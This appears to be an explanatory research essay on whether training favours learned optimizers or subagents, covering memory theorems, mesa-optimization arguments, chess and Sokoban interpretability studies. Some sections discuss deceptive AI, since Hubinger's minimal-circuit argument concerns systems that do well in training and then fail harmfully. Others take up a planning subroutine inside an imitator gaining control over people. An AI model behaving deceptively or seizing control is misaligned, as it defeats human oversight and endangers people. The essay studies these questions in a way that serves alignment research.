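TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. The bound is informative only if ε_opt is small enough that η₁ + η₂ < 1.

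In the proof, a wrong action at the bottleneck loses the agent at least ε_gap, so an agent that loses at most ε_opt overall can choose wrongly there with probability at most η. It therefore takes the first domain's good actions with probability at least 1 − η₁ in the first domain and at most η₂ in the second. The agent sees the same state and goal in both domains, so only its memory can explain the difference.

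In the arrow case, suppose a conveyor belt carries the agent past the arrow at step 1 and to the junction at step 11, where a correct turn earns a reward of 1. The two directions of the arrow are the two domains. Here ρ = 1 and ε_gap = 1, and with γ = 0.99 the discount γ¹¹ is about 0.895. An agent that turns correctly 95% of the time in both domains loses 0.05 × 0.895 ≈ 0.045, so each η is 0.045 / 0.895 = 0.05 and TV is at least 0.90. A stored bit that is wrong 5% of the time meets this bound exactly. The bound falls to 0.60 for an agent that turns correctly 80% of the time, and to zero at 50%, where the agent may have no memory of the arrow.

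Theorem 2 concerns whether someone could read off from the agent's memory what its actions will do. For this, Yamin and colleagues need extra assumptions. They add a set of probe goals, each of which tests a prediction one step ahead. One such goal might reward the agent if its next move takes it to the cell above. They also assume that the value of every action for every probe goal can be predicted from the memory to within an error of ε_val. If the probes match the intended tests to within ε_span, some decoder can recover the probabilities of the next state from the memory, with an error of at most 2(ε_val + ε_span) on those tests. If ε_val is 0.02 and ε_span is 0.01, for example, the error is at most 0.06.

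Theorem 2 is less surprising than it may sound, because its conclusion follows largely from its assumption about the memory. A memory that can predict the payoff of every one-step bet effectively contains a one-step forecast. Theorem 1 doesn't establish this assumption, since an agent can choose well at a bottleneck without being able to answer every probe.

### The gridworld experiment

Yamin and colleagues tested their ideas in ForkWorld, a small grid in which a corridor leads to a fork with an upper and a lower arm. The agent has to reach the end of one arm, and its input includes its position and which end is the goal. In the normal domain, the "up" and "down" actions move the agent in those directions. In the other domain, their effects are swapped. Reaching the correct end gives a reward of 1, each step subtracts 0.01, and an episode lasts at most 50 steps. The researchers trained six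 kinds of agent for 5,000 episodes each, with eight training runs per kind.

They then trained a simple classifier to guess the domain from each agent's internal activity at the fork. They also trained a small network to predict the next cell from that activity and the chosen action. The last column of the table shows that network's error rate and, in brackets, the error rate of always guessing the most common next cell.

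| Agent | Success | Domain guessed on first visit to fork | Domain guessed on later visits | Error in predicting next cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memoryless | 19% | 48% | 50% | 0.28 (0.28) |
| Last three inputs and two actions | 88% | 48% | 97% | 0.33 (0.47) |
| Recurrent, inputs only | 75% | 48% | 97% | 0.17 (0.46) |
| Recurrent, inputs and actions | 78% | 48% | 100% | 0.28 (0.48) |
| Memoryless, told the domain | 100% | | | 0.00 (0.50) |
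| Recurrent, told the domain | 78% | | | 0.00 (0.52) |

The agents with memory tried an arm, saw which way they had moved, and could then correct themselves. Their internal activity shows this, because the domain could not be read from it on the first visit to the fork but could be read almost perfectly afterwards.

The gap between the memoryless agent's 19% and the other agents' scores exaggerates how much memory helps here. A memoryless agent that always pressed "up" for the upper goal would succeed in the normal domain and so reach 50% overall. Yamin and colleagues attribute the lower score to conflicting training signals, which added to the problem of missing information and left the agent hesitating at the fork until time ran out. Even the recurrent agent that was told the domain succeeded only 78% of the time, so the recurrent agents had trouble training too. With eight runs of each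 kind, the differences among the agents with memory are too small to rank them.

The 50% ceiling that Yamin and colleagues also describe for memoryless agents applies only to those that always take the same action in the same cell. An agent can tell from its current input when it is in the wrong arm, so a policy that chooses actions randomly can make turning back likely. For example, a policy for reaching the upper goal could press "down" 80% of the time at the fork. In the lower arm, it would press "up" 16 times out of 17 in the first cell and "down" 80% of the time in the second. In the upper arm, it would press "up" or "down" with equal probability. With no time limit, this policy reaches the upper end before the lower one with probability 7/11, about 64%, in both domains.

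The experiment also falls outside Theorem 1. On its first visit to the fork, an agent that hasn't been told the domain can only guess, and a wrong guess adds two steps. With the published settings, it loses at least 0.019 in one of the domains, about twice what the theorem allows. The theorem covers tasks like the one with the arrow, where the agent can learn the domain before it has to choose. ForkWorld illustrates the same idea in agents that learn the domain by making a mistake.

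### Related theorems about capable agents

*General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that an agent must have learned a predictive model of its environment if it does well on a sufficiently varied set of multi-step goals. The proof assumes that the environment is fully observed and stays the same. Cifuentes and Nayebi both describe how to extract the model by offering the agent bets. The agent chooses between "at most k of the next n attempts will succeed" and "more than k will succeed", and the tester raises k until the choice changes. In an example from Cifuentes, an action succeeds 35% of the time and n is 20. The agent is only roughly optimal and switches at about k = 6, which gives an estimate of 30%.

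If the environment never changes, training can store a model of this kind in the fixed parameters, so the model doesn't have to be memory of past inputs. In ForkWorld, the domain changes from one episode to the next, so the agent has to get that part of its model from what it has just seen.

Cifuentes extends the result to random policies and partial observation, but we can learn little about memory from the extension. For the goals used in the proof, an optimal agent can use its knowledge of the environment to pick one of two bets at the first step and then move at random. Because the goals refer to hidden states, the agent can achieve one without being able to tell that it has.

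Nayebi's theorem on memory is closer to that of Yamin and colleagues, but it requires good performance only on average. It uses pairs of histories that end in the same observation, together with bets on what will happen next. Suppose that for a fraction q of these cases, the agent's memory is the same after both histories, although one makes the event at least ½ + m likely and the other at most ½ − m. Then the agent gives up, on average, at least this share of its best possible success rate:

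q · 2m / (1 + 2m)

If m is 0.4 and the memory merges 20% of the cases, the agent gives up at least about 9%. In the arrow case, an agent without memory merges every pair and m approaches ½, so the share it gives up also approaches ½, which matches its 50% success. Nayebi stresses that what an agent must remember depends on the tasks. No theorem of this type can show that an agent must keep a distinction that none of its goals tests.

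### Where the goal comes from

In all these theorems, the goal comes from outside the agent. In ForkWorld it is a number in the agent's input. In the work of Nayebi and Cifuentes it is a bet or a target that the experimenter sets, and Meng and colleagues call it "externally specified". The theorems show what an agent must remember to pursue a given goal well. They don't show that an agent with memory will acquire a goal, or that part of it will pursue a different one.

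Memory can improve a system's outputs even if the system has no goal. A smoke alarm that sounds only when two of its last three readings are high is more reliable than one that uses a single reading, but it doesn't compare outcomes. Theorem 1 also holds for an agent that looks up its action for every history and goal in a table, without searching or planning.

The results do imply that a subagent needs memory, or some substitute for it, to pursue a goal well when that goal depends on something its present input doesn't show. This is a requirement for good performance, which is weaker than logical necessity, and it applies to the subagent's own inputs. For example, the simulated Nadia needed to remember the empty hook, but the classifier that contained her didn't need to remember earlier questions. A subagent needs no memory to choose well if its present input already shows what matters for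 its goal.

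## Why training might select an agent that has no use for memory

Even if a subagent can pursue its goal without memory, it will emerge only if training favours it. The commenter on the 2018 post suggested that an agent might be the easiest solution to specify. The following year, Hubinger and colleagues described several conditions that could favour a learned optimizer. Memory is one of them, because it gives a system more time to compute, but the others don't involve past inputs. They include how varied the task is, how much a search procedure would compress a complicated policy, whether training can reach such a procedure through small improvements, and which procedures the network can represent.

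A learned optimizer isn't necessarily a subagent or unaligned, so these arguments cover only part of the question.

### Searching in advance or on demand

Training can tune a policy in advance, so that the system responds well without searching, or it can produce a system that searches for a good response to each input. A tourist office faces a similar trade-off when it chooses between printing directions from every hotel to every museum and giving visitors a route-finding app. Printing is easier for one hotel and one museum, but 300 hotels and 50 museums would require 15,000 sets of directions, so the app looks better.

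Hubinger and colleagues measure optimization in bits. Each bit halves the set of candidates, so picking one option out of 1,024 takes 10 bits. They hypothesize that each level of performance requires a minimum number of bits. Training can supply all the bits needed for tic-tac-toe, because a few simple rules give perfect play. Tuning alone did not scale to chess and Go, and the best programs in 2019 used a tree search that developers had written by hand.

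Their toy model has four quantities:

- N is the number of different instances in the environment, each of which needs a completely different policy.
- P is the optimization that training supplies, in bits. It is roughly proportional to the number of training steps.
- x is the optimization that the trained system itself applies to each instance by searching.
- f(x) is the part of P that training must spend to build a system capable of x bits of search.

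Training divides the rest of its budget, P − f(x), among the N instances. The system's own search isn't divided, because all of it goes into the instance at hand. Hubinger and colleagues assume that training picks the x that gives each instance the most optimization in total:

x* = argmaxₓ [(P − f(x))/N + x], where P − f(x) ≥ 0

For example, let f(x) = x² and P = 100. A little more search then adds 1 per unit and subtracts 2x/N, so the best x is N/2, unless the budget runs out before x reaches that value.

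| N | Best x | Tuning per instance | Total per instance | Total without any search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 99.75 | 100.25 | 100 |
| 10 | 5 | 7.5 | 12.5 | 10 |
| 100 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 1 |

At N = 100, the formula N/2 gives x = 50, but that much search would take 2,500 bits. The budget limits x to 10, and training uses the whole budget to build the search.

Whether search helps also depends on f. With f(x) = x², the first bit of search requires few bits, which may be unrealistic. Suppose instead that any search at all requires an extra 30 bits. At N = 10, the best system that searches then gets 9.5 bits per instance, compared with 10 without searching. At N = 100, searching is still much better, giving about 8.4 bits per instance compared with 1.

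The model doesn't include memory. An instance can be a single input, and the system can do all of its searching before it gives its output. The model doesn't include correlation between inputs either, although the 2018 argument depends on it. For a series of unrelated mazes, N is large because each maze needs a different route, even though the mazes are uncorrelated. For a million photographs of cats and dogs, N is much smaller than a million, because the same few cues about ears and snouts work for most of them. The model therefore supports anon1's conclusion that an agent is of little use for classifying photographs, but for a different reason, which doesn't extend to mazes or sudoku.

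### Objections to the model

Hubinger and colleagues also published their paper as a series of posts on the Alignment Forum, where readers questioned its model. One asked how many times gradient descent halves the search space. Someone suggested estimating this from the fraction of all parameter settings that score at least as well as the trained network. If that fraction is one in 1,000, training has halved the search space about 10 times, which amounts to about 10 bits. This is only a rough measure, since it's unclear how to calculate such a fraction when parameters vary continuously.

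A more serious objection concerned f(x), which the model treats as independent of N on the grounds that optimization is the same general procedure everywhere. The critic thought this was plainly false, because an efficient search relies on knowledge of its subject, and training has to build that knowledge in. Some logic problems, for example, are hard in general but easy for a method that exploits their special structure. A coauthor of the paper agreed that f(x) would vary, but expected the amount of search needed in different environments to vary much more. The critic had the opposite intuition.

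The model's conclusion depends on how the cost of search grows with N. If the cost grows in proportion to N, so that f(x) = N·x², the best x is 0.5 whether N is 1, 10 or 100. In that case, training does not favor more search as diversity increases.

Readers also pointed out that search generalizes well only if the system can identify its options, predict what each would lead to and judge how good that outcome would be. For example, a route-finding app with a wrong map sends visitors to the wrong place, however well it searches.

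The longest exchange was about heuristics, rules of thumb that give an answer without comparing options. The critic argued that a large enough network with enough training could play chess well using heuristics alone, and that with unlimited space it could store the best move for every position. The author accepted the point about storage and added a footnote limiting the claim to reasonable amounts of computation. Otherwise, the author held that heuristics do fairly well, some search does better, and more search does better still. The critic made the stronger claim that heuristics are enough for any level of performance.

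A third participant offered a counterexample, a game based on SHA-256, which is a standard function that scrambles any text into 256 bits. The one-player version starts with a random string. On each of ten turns, the player adds "A" or "B" to the string and replaces it with its scrambled version. The player wins if the final result begins with a 1. About half of the 1,024 possible sequences win, but nobody knows a rule of thumb for telling which. A player who calculates the results before moving has to check two sequences on average to find a winning one, while a player who guesses wins half the time. Remembering earlier games doesn't help either player.

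The critic replied that the claim was about "realistic" tasks, and admitted to having no definition of those. The counterexample shows that search can be valuable when memory of past inputs is useless, but we can't learn from this toy model how many of the tasks developers care about resemble it.

### Compressing a complicated policy

A policy that would be long to write out may be short to specify as a search, as with the sudoku solver. Training methods generally favour simple solutions, so they could favour a learned optimizer in such cases.

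Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a single long maze. Suppose the way out takes 2,000 steps, each in one of four directions. Writing out the route takes 4,000 bits. A route-finding program of 300 characters, at 8 bits per character, takes 2,400 bits and would also solve other mazes. If the way out takes 1,000 steps, the written route is shorter than the program. Compression can therefore favour search even if training contains only one maze, whereas the toy model makes search nearly worthless at N = 1.

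Some tasks have no pattern to compress. If a classifier has to learn random labels for random noise, no procedure is shorter than a list of the answers. Some systems also can't compress at all. For example, a table that learns a separate output for every input will never be a learned optimizer.

However, compression favours any short general rule, and search is only one kind. Long multiplication replaces an endless table of products, but it doesn't compare options or have an objective. We can predict that training will produce a search procedure only if search is shorter than the other general rules for the task.

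### Reaching a search procedure by small steps

Gradient descent also has to be able to reach a network that performs search. Hubinger and colleagues call a learned procedure reachable if a path of gradually improving networks leads to it. The path can include a few setbacks, but training might never cross a long stretch where performance gets worse. Search is complex, and a large part of it may have to be in place before it improves performance. For example, listing possible moves doesn't help a network that can't evaluate them.

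This is a bigger problem than the extra 30 bits in the example above. A large enough budget could accommodate those bits, but gradient descent can't build toward something that only helps later. A gradual path may still exist for some tasks. A network that guesses one move and checks it for blunders does better than one that only guesses, and checking a second move could improve it again.

Model capacity, the range of procedures a network can represent, can make search more or less likely to emerge. A network with more capacity is more likely to be able to represent a search. But it also has room for many separate heuristics, whereas a small network has to compress what it learns in order to perform well. In the exchange about chess, the critic predicted that if a network seemed to be searching, a larger one with the same training would not search.

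### Experiments on task diversity

Recent experiments have tested part of the argument about diversity by studying in-context learning, in which a network receives several worked examples followed by a new question in one input, while its parameters stay fixed. A network trained on a pool of tasks can either memorize the pool and recognize which task it faces, or learn a general method that also works on new tasks.

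*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) explains the outcome as a trade-off between accuracy and complexity. Memorizing almost always fits the training data better, but it requires a more complex solution, especially when the pool of tasks is diverse. A network trained on few tasks may generalize at first and later switch to memorizing, and the switch takes far longer when there are many tasks. Wider networks behaved more like memorizers, which fits the idea that extra capacity reduces the pressure to compress.

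In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), a model trained on 10 tasks got worse at new tasks as training continued, while a model trained on 100 tasks improved steadily. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) proposes that above a critical level of diversity, networks settle on the general method and never memorize.

The variety of training tasks matters as well as their number. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) trained 480 models on pools of 4 to 2,048 tasks and varied how different the tasks in a pool could be, using an angle from 15° to 180°. The models needed a pool that spanned roughly 120° to handle tasks very unlike those in training, and adding layers didn't change that threshold.

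If the worked examples count as part of the present input, these networks are memoryless functions, so diversity can push even a memoryless function towards a general method. But that method may be a fixed formula, such as one for fitting a line to points. The experiments compare general methods with memorized ones, whereas Hubinger and colleagues' argument depends on how search compares with heuristics.

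There is little direct evidence on this. *Position* (2026) notes that most research into the inner workings of networks describes what a network computes but leaves open why training produced that computation. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) also describes a chess network that has both look-ahead and learned preferences that override it.

### Short programs and fast programs

A short program can be extremely slow. One way to sort cards is to shuffle them until they happen to be in order. The instructions fit in one sentence, but ten cards have 3,628,800 possible orders, so sorting them this way takes about that many shuffles on average.

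The 2022 post *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* uses this difference against the compression argument. Human programmers like short programs because they want to save their own time. A neural network can do only a fixed amount of computation in each pass, for instance 50 sequential steps of 100 million multiplications and additions each. Any computation it uses to compare options is unavailable for better heuristics. The post concludes that training is much less likely to produce search than people commonly believe, except in tasks such as randomized mazes, where shortcuts are rare.

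John Wentworth, a researcher who had defended the compression argument, objected to the post's definition of search as evaluating many candidates and returning the best. He counts as search any procedure that can take in a wide range of problems and return solutions. He argued that people solve hard problems largely by breaking them into parts and drawing analogies, comparing few complete solutions. The post's author agreed that people work this way but wouldn't call it search.

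That part of the dispute is about what a word means, and it matters less for subagents than it seems to. A system can choose outputs because of their outcomes without listing many candidates, and the post accepts that training might select for such goal-directed behaviour. The other part is about which functions gradient descent tends to find. One commenter argued that simple behaviours correspond to more parameter settings, so training is more likely to find them. The author replied that gradient descent tends to find functions that are small by a numerical measure, which need not have short descriptions. Neither of them tested this on a network that could have learned either search or heuristics.

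Hubinger and colleagues had predicted that penalizing description length would favour learned optimizers and that penalizing computing time would disfavour them. A system that has to be fast does better with useful rules worked out in advance, during training.

### The conjecture about minimal circuits

This led them to a conjecture about Boolean circuits, which are networks of logic gates that each turn a few true-or-false signals into one. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the longest chain of gates from input to output. The conjecture is that if a circuit solves a problem with the smallest possible size or depth, it can't be a learned optimizer. Signals in such a circuit never loop back, so it has no memory. The conjecture would therefore rule out learned optimizers in an extreme class of memoryless systems.

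Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, had asked a closely related question in *Open question* (2018). He imagined a circuit containing an agent that has its own goal and predicts well only because this serves that goal. The agent must decide whether to predict well. During training the answer is always yes, so a smaller circuit could hard-code "yes" and leave out the reasoning. Christiano couldn't prove this, because the agent's reasoning might be so entangled with the useful computation that no efficient method could separate them.

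In *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019), Hubinger argued that the answer is probably no comfort. He calls a system deceptive if it does well in training and then fails in a harmful way. His argument has two premises:

1. For some set of natural tasks, the smallest circuit that does well on all of them searches for a policy and then runs it. Such a task might be to classify a picture using training examples supplied with it.
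2. On at least one of these tasks, the policy that the circuit finds is deceptive.

Hubinger then combines the tasks into one large task, which can start in any of them and never moves from one to another. The minimal circuit for the set is also minimal for the combined task, so there is a single task whose minimal circuit behaves deceptively. The first premise alone refutes the 2019 conjecture, because a circuit that searches for a policy is a learned optimizer.

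The combination step is simple, so the proof's soundness depends on its premises. One commenter noticed that the proof uses no property of deception and would work just as well for any other feature of a circuit. Another disputed the first premise, arguing that developers train image classifiers because they don't know how to write a good one directly, but the smallest circuit could have the finished classifier built in and skip the training.

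Hubinger answered that built-in solutions take up gates too. If a learning procedure needs a million gates and each stored solution needs 200, storing solutions takes fewer gates up to 5,000 problems and more after that. He also gave the example of finding the lowest point of any bowl-shaped function, and said he would be surprised if the fastest method weren't something like stepping downhill. The commenter conceded that a table of answers would do worse than learning on an unlimited range of problems, but still expected clever heuristics to beat learning.

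So the counterexample to the conjecture depends on a condition that nobody in the exchange proved. The conjecture also has limited direct relevance to real networks. Christiano thought the question had little importance of its own, because almost all realistic training strongly favors simplicity, and gradient descent doesn't look for the smallest circuit.

### Planning inside an imitator

Christiano's shortcut reappears in an argument about systems that learn to imitate people. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, AI Magazine, November 2025) argues that an advanced system of this kind would probably not cause human extinction. An earlier preprint gives the detailed reasoning.

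Suppose an imitator contains a subagent with its own goal and a part that works out what a person would do. In training, the subagent's only useful contribution is to let the imitation pass through as the output. A constant signal would do that equally well. Cohen and Hutter therefore expect gradient descent to gradually remove the subagent and put its parameters to better use. They acknowledge that this argument isn't conclusive and that it depends on the network's architecture, particularly on whether the two parts share parameters.

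Their argument works best against a subagent that adds nothing to performance, and is weaker when the system gets the right answer by pursuing the subagent's goal. The maze system that heads for red things has the wrong goal, but as long as all the doors are red, removing that goal would make it worse at reaching doors.

Imitation may itself provide a use for planning. Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, argues that a good imitator of human decisions should learn an approximation of the process behind them, and that this process involves planning. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, made a similar point in 2023. Cohen and Hutter call their reconstruction of it the "rational subroutine" argument:

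1. An imitator that can simulate people choosing means to their ends contains the ability to do such reasoning.
2. The part that does this reasoning will probably discover that gaining control over people is the best way to achieve its ends, and so it will do that.

Cohen and Hutter give two answers. One is that the argument depends on confusing two kinds of planning. People plan reasonably well but a bit lazily, and an imitator needs to simulate that kind of planning. It has no obvious need for a planner that would use every available resource to reach a goal.

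Their other answer is that producing a plan doesn't carry it out. A planning subroutine needs a goal, a set of available actions and a description of what those actions do. Suppose the goal is to manufacture computers, and the actions are keystrokes that send emails and access a bank account. The subroutine returns a list of keystrokes, but no computers get made unless something types those keystrokes, and the argument gives no reason to think that any part of the imitator would.

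Cohen and Hutter identify one exception. If the subroutine's available actions consisted of writing values into the memory where its output is stored, then finishing the plan would also carry it out. But the imitator doesn't need to give the subroutine that problem to predict a person.

This rebuttal is about danger and doesn't refute the first step, that imitation can make training favor a planner, such as the simulated Nadia, even when the questions are unrelated.

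Cohen and Hutter also consider a 2008 argument by Yudkowsky, in which the subagent's goal is accurate prediction. Predicting well may require decisions about what to think about next, and a part of the system could make those decisions to serve that goal. They reply that these decisions have only ever had effects inside the computation. The simplest model that would serve such a subagent covers only that computation, so the subagent would have no reason to try to influence anything outside it.

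Even if their case for imitators succeeds, it covers few of the language models that people use. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes all leading language models as agents trained by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for straying too far from a purely predictive model. The reward pushes these systems to choose outputs for their results, which imitation alone would not do.

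## Planning within a single pass of a network

Hubinger and colleagues thought that memory favours learned optimizers because a network that saves its intermediate results can continue a search from one pass to the next. Memory used this way is working space, which a system can have without remembering past inputs, although the same mechanism, such as a recurrent state, can serve both purposes.

Suppose a network with 15 layers receives a picture of a maze and marks squares by their distance from the exit. The first layer marks the squares next to the exit, and each later layer marks the squares next to those already marked, so one pass marks squares up to 15 steps from the exit. If a traveller in the maze stands 40 steps away, the pass ends before the marks reach him. A network that saves its marks and runs again on the same picture reaches 30 steps on the second pass and 45 on the third.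 A network with 40 layers can reach him in one pass without saving any marks.

In symbols, let U be one pass, o the picture and h₀ the blank state at the start:

h₁ = U(h₀, o), h₂ = U(h₁, o), h₃ = U(h₂, o)

Since h₀ is always the same, h₃ depends only on o. The three passes together compute a memoryless function of the picture. A deeper network could compute the same function in a single pass, because adding layers gives a network more time to compute, just as saving results does.

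*Clarifying mesa-optimization*, a post from the winter 2022 cohort of an alignment research programme, applies this to ResNets and to transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Both have a residual stream, a running record that every layer reads and adds to. Early layers could store the consequences of several actions in this stream, and a later layer could compare them.

The post nevertheless argues that training is unlikely to produce a tidy search. A recurrent network can apply the same parameters repeatedly, but a network that runs once must store a similar procedure in each layer that uses it, which takes more parameters. The post therefore predicts that training would produce a stack of heuristics with some features of search, like the thinking of a grandmaster who has one second to move. It extends this prediction to networks trained to play chess, and researchers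 have since examined one such network closely.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that normally combines a neural network with an external tree search. The network's policy part gives each legal move a probability, which the search uses to decide which lines to explore. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the policy network without the search. The network receives a board position and outputs move probabilities after one pass. A program that used a slightly smaller network without search reached ratings above 2600 on the chess website Lichess, far better than most amateurs.

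The network has 15 layers and 109 million parameters. It keeps a list of numbers for each of the 64 squares, and every layer updates these lists. Each layer has 24 attention heads, which pass information between squares. Jenner and colleagues guessed that if the network considers a future move, it stores information about that move in the list for the square where the piece would land.

In one of Jenner and colleagues' puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. They count each player's turn as a separate move, so the rook's move is the third. If the network chooses the knight move because it leads to checkmate, its choice should depend on the information it has stored at h4.

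They tested this with activation patching. Activations are the numbers a network computes during a pass, and patching replaces some of them with numbers from a different pass:

1. Run the network on the puzzle and note the probability it gives to the winning move.
2. Change one piece so that the winning move no longer works, run the network on this altered board and save the activations.
3. Run the original puzzle again, but at one layer overwrite the activations on one square with those saved from the altered board.
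4. Let the remaining layers finish, and measure how far the probability of the winning move has fallen.

If the probability falls a lot, the overwritten square held information at that layer that the network needed to find the move.

The altered board has to differ in a way that matters only to a player who looks ahead. If an enemy pawn attacks g6, a crude rule of thumb is enough to reject the knight move. Jenner and colleagues generated a few hundred small changes for a typical puzzle. They kept those that cut Leela's probability for the winning move to under 10% but had little effect on a much weaker network with 390,000 parameters. From these they chose the change that affected the weak network least.

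They measured the effects in log odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p) for a move with probability p. At layer 10, overwriting the landing square of the third move reduced the log odds of the winning move by 1.88 on average, enough to take a move from 50% to about 13%. For comparison, they took the largest effect among the 61 squares other than the altered square and the landing squares of the first and third moves. This averaged 0.55, enough to take a move from 50% to about 37%.

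The important square also changed from layer to layer. In early layers, the largest effect came from the altered square, the only place where the two inputs differ. In the middle layers, the landing square of the third move became important, and in late layers the landing square of the first move dominated. This order is expected if the network works out the later move and then uses it to choose the present one.

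The twelfth attention head in layer 12 seems to make this connection. An attention head assigns each pair of squares a weight that controls how much information passes from one to the other, for 4,096 weights in all. Jenner and colleagues set to zero the one weight for information passing from the third move's landing square to the first move's. In more than 10% of puzzles, this reduced the log odds of the winning move by more than 1.5, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect.

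Other heads appear to compute what a piece could do after a future move. Jenner and colleagues found 22 heads whose weights follow the moves of a knight, 27 that follow a bishop's and 29 that follow a rook's. When the third move was a rook move, for example, they stopped the rook heads from carrying information away from the square where the rook would land. In 60% of puzzles, blocking the heads for the relevant piece reduced the log odds of the best move by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. These heads are spread fairly evenly over the 15 layers, which fits the remark in *Clarifying mesa-optimization* that a network without recurrence must repeat similar machinery at several depths.

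Finally, Jenner and colleagues trained a probe, a small model that predicts a particular fact from a network's activations. Given the landing square of the first move, the probe predicted the landing square of the third with 92% accuracy. A probe trained on a copy of Leela with random parameters reached only 15%, so the first probe wasn't computing the third move on its own.

### Earlier boards and selected puzzles

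Leela originally received the last eight board positions, which would have made it a poor example of planning without past inputs. Jenner and colleagues trained it further to behave the same with or without the earlier boards, then gave it only the current board in all their experiments. The retrained network was as strong as the original on the puzzles and in games against it.

The network they studied therefore looks ahead without any memory of past inputs, so look-ahead does not logically require such memory. The result is weaker evidence about how look-ahead emerges, because the network had already learned to play while receiving earlier boards, and the further training may only have removed its reliance on them. That reliance was usually small, since replacing the earlier boards with zeros or made-up boards hardly changed the output in most positions. In some positions it changed the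 output a lot, for unclear reasons.

Even the original network stored nothing from one pass to the next. The surrounding software supplied the eight boards on every pass, much as a chat program resends a conversation.

Leela's training was also unusually likely to encourage look-ahead. The network learned to match the results of tree searches run by an earlier version of the program, so in effect it had to produce in one pass an answer that a search had reached by running a network many times. Look-ahead might be less useful to a network trained on the moves of amateurs playing quickly.

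The selection of puzzles limits the result further. Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess and kept about 22,500, or 2.5%. They kept a puzzle only if the weak network gave each of the player's correct moves a probability of at most 10%, Leela gave each of them at least 50%, and the weak network gave the opponent's reply at least 50%. The remaining puzzles are difficult, Leela solves them, and the opponent's reply is fairly obvious.

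These choices make look-ahead easier to detect. In a quiet position with ten reasonable moves, there may be no particular third move for a probe to find. The probe's 92% accuracy on these puzzles therefore doesn't measure how often Leela looks ahead in ordinary play. Jenner and colleagues don't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position.

The selection also favoured sacrifices. In 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% before selection, the first two moves land on the same square, usually because the opponent captures the piece that has just moved. In the other 17%, the effects were generally much weaker, and removing the single weight in the twelfth head did less damage than removing all the others, the reverse of the main result. That head may therefore be specialized for sacrifices and do something else in other positions.

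### Longer lines and discarded solutions

Jenner and colleagues looked for one future move along one line of play. They didn't test whether Leela compares several lines, which is closer to what most people mean by search. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the study to more future moves and more than one line, using the same retrained network.

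Cruz also used 2,200 puzzles with seven moves, four by the player and three by the opponent. Probes could still predict the landing square of the seventh move, but only somewhat more accurately than probes on a random network, and their accuracy was low. They predicted the fifth move more accurately, and overwriting its square affected the choice of the first move in most types of puzzle. The seventh move seems close to the limit of how far ahead this network looks.

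The twelfth head in layer 12 was important for these longer lines too. It responded to a player giving up a piece on one square and then moving to another, whether at the start of the line or later. This suggests a reusable procedure rather than a separate rule for each depth. But Leela relied more on the twelfth head when the line ended in checkmate, and more on the seventeenth head in the same layer when it didn't.

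To test whether Leela compares lines, Cruz selected 609 puzzles with two first moves that were about equally good and that Leela chose with a probability of around one half each. Overwriting the third move's square in one line often made Leela more likely to choose the first move of the other. Comparing the lines would have this effect, since damage to one should make the other look better. Cruz concludes that Leela considers several lines but can't say definitively whether this is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

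*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* replicates the look-ahead results and shows that Leela doesn't always act on its look-ahead. It applies the network's final output stage to the activations after each layer, which shows the move the network would choose if it stopped there. In many puzzles, the right move ranked first at some intermediate layer but not in the final output. Using criteria like those of Jenner and colleagues, the paper collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles and 23,601 solved ones.

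Look-ahead still worked in the forgotten puzzles. Overwriting the third move's landing square reduced the probability Leela still gave the right move, and probes found the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in the solved puzzles. This partly answers the worry about studying only Leela's successes, but a puzzle counted as forgotten only if an intermediate layer had found the right move.

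Of the forgotten puzzles, 87.3% had solutions that involved a sacrifice, and in 68.3% Leela chose a quiet move instead. The paper suggests that late layers apply a learned preference for safe play, which is sensible in ordinary games but wrong in these positions. When the researchers adjusted the activations to reduce the influence of the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

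This intervention supports the explanation, but its effect could have another cause. Bold moves are often right in puzzles, so pushing a network towards them should help it solve more puzzles whether or not it had found the answer earlier. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same adjustment recovered 62.4% of the forgotten ones, but it also solved 34.4% of those that no layer had solved before. The gap between these figures is better evidence for the override than the 71.7% alone.

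### Using state to gain time in Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto target squares on a small grid. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The whole board is visible, and earlier boards add no information relevant to the next move. If stored state improves play, it must do so in some way other than supplying missing information.

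Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, studied a 1.29-million-parameter network that carries state from move to move. It has three recurrent layers and runs them three times before each move. To give it extra time, they showed it the same starting board for six steps without carrying out its moves, and it solved 4.7% more levels. Difficult levels benefited most, and the gain began to shrink with more than 16 extra steps.

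The network also sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, even though each step reduced its reward by 0.1 points. Most of these circles began in the first five steps of a level. Taufeeque and colleagues suspected that the network was delaying until its plan was ready, and two tests supported this. Giving it six extra steps at the start removed about 75% of the early circles. The other test replaced each circle with standing still for the same number of steps. In at least 60% of levels, the network then made the same moves for at least the next 30 steps, so the walking itself was mostly unnecessary.

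In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained probes to read the network's plans and see what it does with the time. For each square, one probe predicted whether the player would step there again and from which direction. Another predicted whether a box would leave the square and in which direction. Together, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When Bush and colleagues made the network wait for five steps, giving it 15 extra rounds of computation, the routes matched its later moves increasingly well.

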